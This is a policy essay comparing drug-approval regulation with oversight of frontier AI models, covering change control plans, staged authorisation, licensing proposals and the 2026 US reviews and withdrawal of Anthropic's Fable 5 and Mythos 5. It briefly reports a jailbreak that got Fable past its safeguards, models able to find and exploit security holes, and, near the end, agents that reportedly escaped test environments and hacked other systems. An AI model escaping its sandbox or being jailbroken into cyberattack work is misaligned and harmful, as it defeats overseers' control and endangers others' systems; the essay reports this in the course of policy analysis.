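Medical device regulators already partly address changes after approval through predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the original approval covers them. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) have all issued guidance on such plans for devices that use machine learning, according to Medical Device Developments. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* notes that UK device regulations do not yet formally provide for the plans, although the agency supports them. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that draft reforms would add requirements for them.

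For example, the maker of a tool that drafts medical notes might plan to retrain it every three months. The plan could allow the maker to release each new version only if it makes no more mistakes than the approved one on a fixed set of recorded consultations. The maker would have to apply again if it wanted the tool to suggest diagnoses as well.

A plan like this would suit the February patch. The developer could get permission in advance for any patch that adds refusals, as long as the model still passes its other tests. The plan could also cover web access if the developer had already decided how to test it. The customer's fine-tuning is harder to cover, because the customer didn't write the plan and the developer may not know what data the customer will use. The October successor probably differs too much from the original for anyone to have described the changes in January.

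The plan also needs a test that separates acceptable updates from unacceptable ones. For the note-drafting tool, the intended use provides that test. For a general-purpose model, a capability threshold could provide part of the test. The developer could update the model freely as long as it stayed below the threshold for, say, help with biological weapons. But the model's medical advice could still get worse without breaching the plan.

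### Staged authorisation and monitoring

The UK commission doubted that regulators could keep checking every change before sale. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes it as saying that this will become "more difficult and impractical" under the current framework as devices become more adaptive, and that the framework also makes it hard to keep models up to date. The second point gives real-world support to the worry about the February patch, since a framework that slows down changes also delays repairs.

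The commission proposed staged authorisation, which it compared to learner drivers' L-plates. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a hospital or clinic would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits. The model would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in practice, and monitoring would continue for as long as it was in use. HTN adds that the early sites would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI, and that manufacturers could be fined for breaking the rules.

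In October the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government still has to carry them out. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

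The record for drugs gives some reason to worry. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies in connection with the FDA's 2008 approvals. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 and the agency was reviewing another 8, according to the study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. The other 51, or 60%, were neither finished nor under review.

This covers only one year's drugs, and it may be cheaper to monitor software than to run another clinical trial, because a computer can log every answer. But someone still has to check which answers were wrong, and for medical advice that may mean finding out what happened to the patient.

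Staged authorisation should give the company a reason to collect the evidence during the first stage, while it still wants full authorisation from the regulator. Once the company has full authorisation, that reason disappears, as it did for the drug companies, and the regulator would have to rely on fines or the threat of withdrawal.

The scheme also depends on a hospital supervising the learner. The developer of a general chatbot could start with a few selected customers, but once the public has access, no one supervises the chatbot as a hospital would.

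### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead of the model in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This would avoid most questions about whether a changed model needs new approval. A developer could have the same duties however it changed the model, and examiners could look at how it tests changes and protects its systems.

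Banking shows how much work ongoing oversight can involve. Carpenter and Ezell report that US regulators follow hundreds, if not thousands, of indicators for each bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Regulated firms also set up compliance departments, whose reports make the firms easier to observe. AI developers have had much less oversight of this kind. Many are reluctant to share information about their models, and some of their internal testing may not be documented.

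Regulating developers leaves open how to handle customers who fine-tune a model after approval. There may be too many of them to supervise the way regulators supervise banks. Examining a developer's procedures also has limits, because a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. That is a reason to test the model as well. For drugs, the FDA both inspects factories and reviews clinical trials.

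### Risks before release

All these replies concern what happens after approval, but a model can do harm before anyone sells it. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a drug that fails in development mostly goes unused, with little risk that someone will seize it and use it for something else. A thief who copies a model's parameters, however, has the whole product. The developer may also use an unreleased model internally, and some of the AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for a large training run, or for operating the datacentre where it takes place.

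Drug regulation has an early gate too, since a company needs permission before it tests a drug on people. Salvador's scheme, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, puts one earlier still. It covers any model whose planned training would use more than a set amount of computation:

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation with details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how its abilities will develop. The regulator also verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
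2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up the requirements for deployment. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model meets the requirements, the regulator sets the conditions under which the developer may deploy it.
4. After deployment, the developer has continuing safety and security duties.

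The first gate differs from drug approval because there is no model to test yet. The regulator has to rely on forecasts, but *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities can appear suddenly and recommends estimating them at checkpoints during training. Security is easier to judge in advance, because inspectors can examine a developer's defences against theft before the model exists.

Internal use is harder to control. Salvador lists unauthorised deployment, including inside the company, among the main challenges for the scheme, and recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Someone selling an unapproved drug usually needs the cooperation of doctors or insurers, whereas a developer can run a model on its own computers to write the company's code. Carpenter and Ezell think companies supplying the computing power might notice a large training run.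 Those suppliers would find it harder to tell what the developer did with the model afterwards.

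## Licensing proposals and the US reviews of 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing general-purpose AI models at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. He said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. Smaller companies and open-source projects below that level would not have needed one.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, testified at the same hearing. Carpenter and Ezell quote his request for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would evaluate "large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit". The review would have applied when a company wanted to release a product to a very large number of people.

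In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards only for models capable enough to threaten public safety. One option for enforcing the standards was to require a licence to deploy such a model, or even to develop one. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before release and reporting incidents. This is closer to licensing a firm than to approving a drug, because the senators did not specify results a model had to achieve.

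Congress enacted none of these proposals. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring developers to report test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Objections to any licence

Even if a regulator knew exactly what to test and when a changed model counted as new, the compliance costs of licensing would fall hardest on small firms. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), writes that economists were less surprised than most when Altman asked for a licensing scheme, since established companies can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), argue that having fewer suppliers is also a safety risk, because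 more products then share the same flaws.

Altman's version answers much of this objection, because a start-up that stays below the threshold needs no licence. The exemption helps less as training gets cheaper and smaller firms reach the threshold. An AI agency might not mind a market with only three or four developers, since a few firms are easier to monitor.

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Thierer and Chilson argue that regulators who oversee a single industry are the most prone to capture, which means serving the firms they regulate instead of the public. The best reply is that a licensing agency has less room for favours if it must publish its standards and defend its decisions in court. Companies can also reach officials when there is no agency, as the events of May 2026 showed.

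Thierer and Chilson also doubt that one agency could know enough. Someone who understands how a model works may know little about policing or transport, while existing agencies employ people who know those fields. They argue that an agency for all uses of AI would become "a miniature version of all of government". This is a strong argument against the central agency Tutt wanted, but a licence that depends on a few dangerous abilities would need a much narrower range of specialists. The US government already has some of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had reportedly done 40 evaluations of unreleased models by May 2026 (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

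Developers who never apply are harder to deal with. Carpenter and Ezell point out that any licensing scheme depends on detecting violations and having an organisation to punish, and that strict rules in one country may drive laboratories to another. As an encouraging precedent, they note that Europe long had laxer drug approval than the United States but moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe stricter. The precedent helps less in the short term, because a company still needed FDA approval to sell a European drug to Americans while Europe was catching up, whereas anyone can download a foreign model once its developer publishes the parameters.

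Carpenter and Ezell reply more generally that drug approval didn't start out complete either. The 1906 law only let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. Regulators and scientists then learned from experience. In some fields, for example, the FDA now approves most new drugs based on stand-in measurements such as tumour growth, which researchers can observe sooner than deaths.

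Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could similarly help regulators learn how to define a model and which tests are informative. Guha and colleagues argued in 2023 that these rules have feasibility problems too. Carpenter and Ezell agree, but licensing would face many of the same problems, so solving them would help with both. The history of drug regulation also gives some support to acting early on the most dangerous products, since vaccines had something like an approval requirement from 1902, four years before the general drug law.

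### The 2026 orders

The US government's attitude changed because of Mythos, an Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public for the time being, because the model could find and exploit security holes in software across the economy. The company gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could improve their defences.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process for releasing such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law reported the remark in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

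The White House then drafted an order and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign it on 21 May. He called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. The leaked draft invited developers to give the government access to their models 90 days before launch and ruled out mandatory licensing, which made it much milder than Hassett's remark.

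Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, as Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, but with 30 days instead of 90. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) helps develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the order does not limit how long the public might then wait.

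One section of the order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. The disclaimer covers only that section and doesn't restrict the government's powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both products for every customer. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has more safeguards.

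The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The controls were aimed at foreigners, but in effect they recalled the product from Americans as well.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. It described this as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak, and that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would more or less stop new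 releases.

That argument is convincing if Anthropic's description is accurate. But Anthropic is the company under restriction, and outsiders can't compare its description with the government's evidence.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

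### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

While the Anthropic models were still restricted, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

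Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use new models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The White House has not published the voluntary framework, which it says it completed on 1 August. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers.

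### Comparison with drug approval

| Feature | Drug approval | US model reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An executive order for the voluntary reviews; export-control powers for the June withdrawal |
| Published standard | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, and benefits that outweigh risks for the intended use | None; the benchmark and the framework are secret |
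| Required evidence | Animal studies, clinical trials and manufacturing data from the company | No published list; the government tests cyberattack ability |
| Reasons given | The FDA tells the company what is wrong with its application | Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details |
| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then the courts | The order creates no right to one; Anthropic negotiated privately |

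The missing legal basis matters most if a company refuses to take part. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have required a permit without citing an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one. Export controls partly avoid this problem because they rest on a statute, but that statute covers what foreigners may receive, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for the public.

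A company that does take part has little basis for contesting the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and that the order sets no deadlines for a response. Without a defined standard, a developer would also struggle to show that the NSA had misclassified its model.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the cyberattack tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on them. But the government could publish the threshold and keep the tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have done this for decades, for instance by stating the encryption key lengths they cover. She also proposes letting developers release their models when the review period ends, unless the government cites a specific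 legal power and explains why it is using that power.

Drug law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard, but the secretary must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. No such hearing was available to Anthropic during the 19 days its models were offline.

### Is this licensing?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the reviews were "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than the FDA, which at least has to decide on technical grounds. Conner reached much the same conclusion in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI took note.

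That inference is plausible but hard to prove, because OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway. Still, a company that delays a launch at the government's request and proceeds once the government agrees has in practice waited for permission. The 2026 reviews therefore came close to giving the government the veto it would have under approval regulation, but no public rule set out which tests a developer had to do or pass. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence.

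Vague requirements also make it hard to rule out political motives. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government used export controls to continue the dispute. With published standards, outsiders could at least check whether the government was treating Anthropic the same way as its competitors.

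Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), written in the week of the June order, argues that the benchmark is a good foundation for a binding review. Many AI harms are hard to measure, but examiners can check whether a model finds and exploits a real vulnerability. According to the article, the government only had to make the review mandatory, because a voluntary one can't restrain a reckless developer.

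The Fable episode complicates this because both sides already knew that the underlying model was very good at finding vulnerabilities. They disagreed about whether someone could get past its safeguards, and whether the result would be worse than what other public models offered. Measuring raw ability with a benchmark would not settle either question. A binding review would also need a standard for how well safeguards have to work, and "no jailbreaks" can't be that standard if Anthropic is right that nobody can achieve it.

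Lyons, writing for AEI before the order, opposed any government vetting. He thought models were so unpredictable that certifying them as safe would give only false reassurance. He also pointed out that Anthropic had held Mythos back without a government mandate. That is good evidence that a careful company can restrain itself, but it doesn't show that the next developer to build such a model will do the same.

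Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make today's AI possible, takes the opposite view. According to IT之家's *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said on a podcast in October that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do at a cost of around a billion dollars. Unlike the 2026 reviews, Hinton's proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer. Lyons's point about competition would also apply more strongly to it, since few start-ups could spend close to a billion dollars on testing.

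### Blocking a model without approving it first

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. In its June statement, it asked for a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. A bill the company had been circulating in Congress leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

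This reverses the burden of proof in drug approval, where an unapproved drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's bill, a model would stay on the market in that case. The company would get the reasons and the independent judge it lacked in June. But the standard is demanding, especially for a new model that the government may have had little time to study. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

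The European Union doesn't require prior approval of general-purpose models either, although developers of the riskiest ones must evaluate them and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These powers resemble the American drug law of 1906 more than that of 1962, since the regulator can remove a product but doesn't have to approve it first.

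The Commission may soon test how far these powers reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such research. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model once it is on sale but not the testing done before then.

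The US government has added outside audits to its voluntary approach. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.
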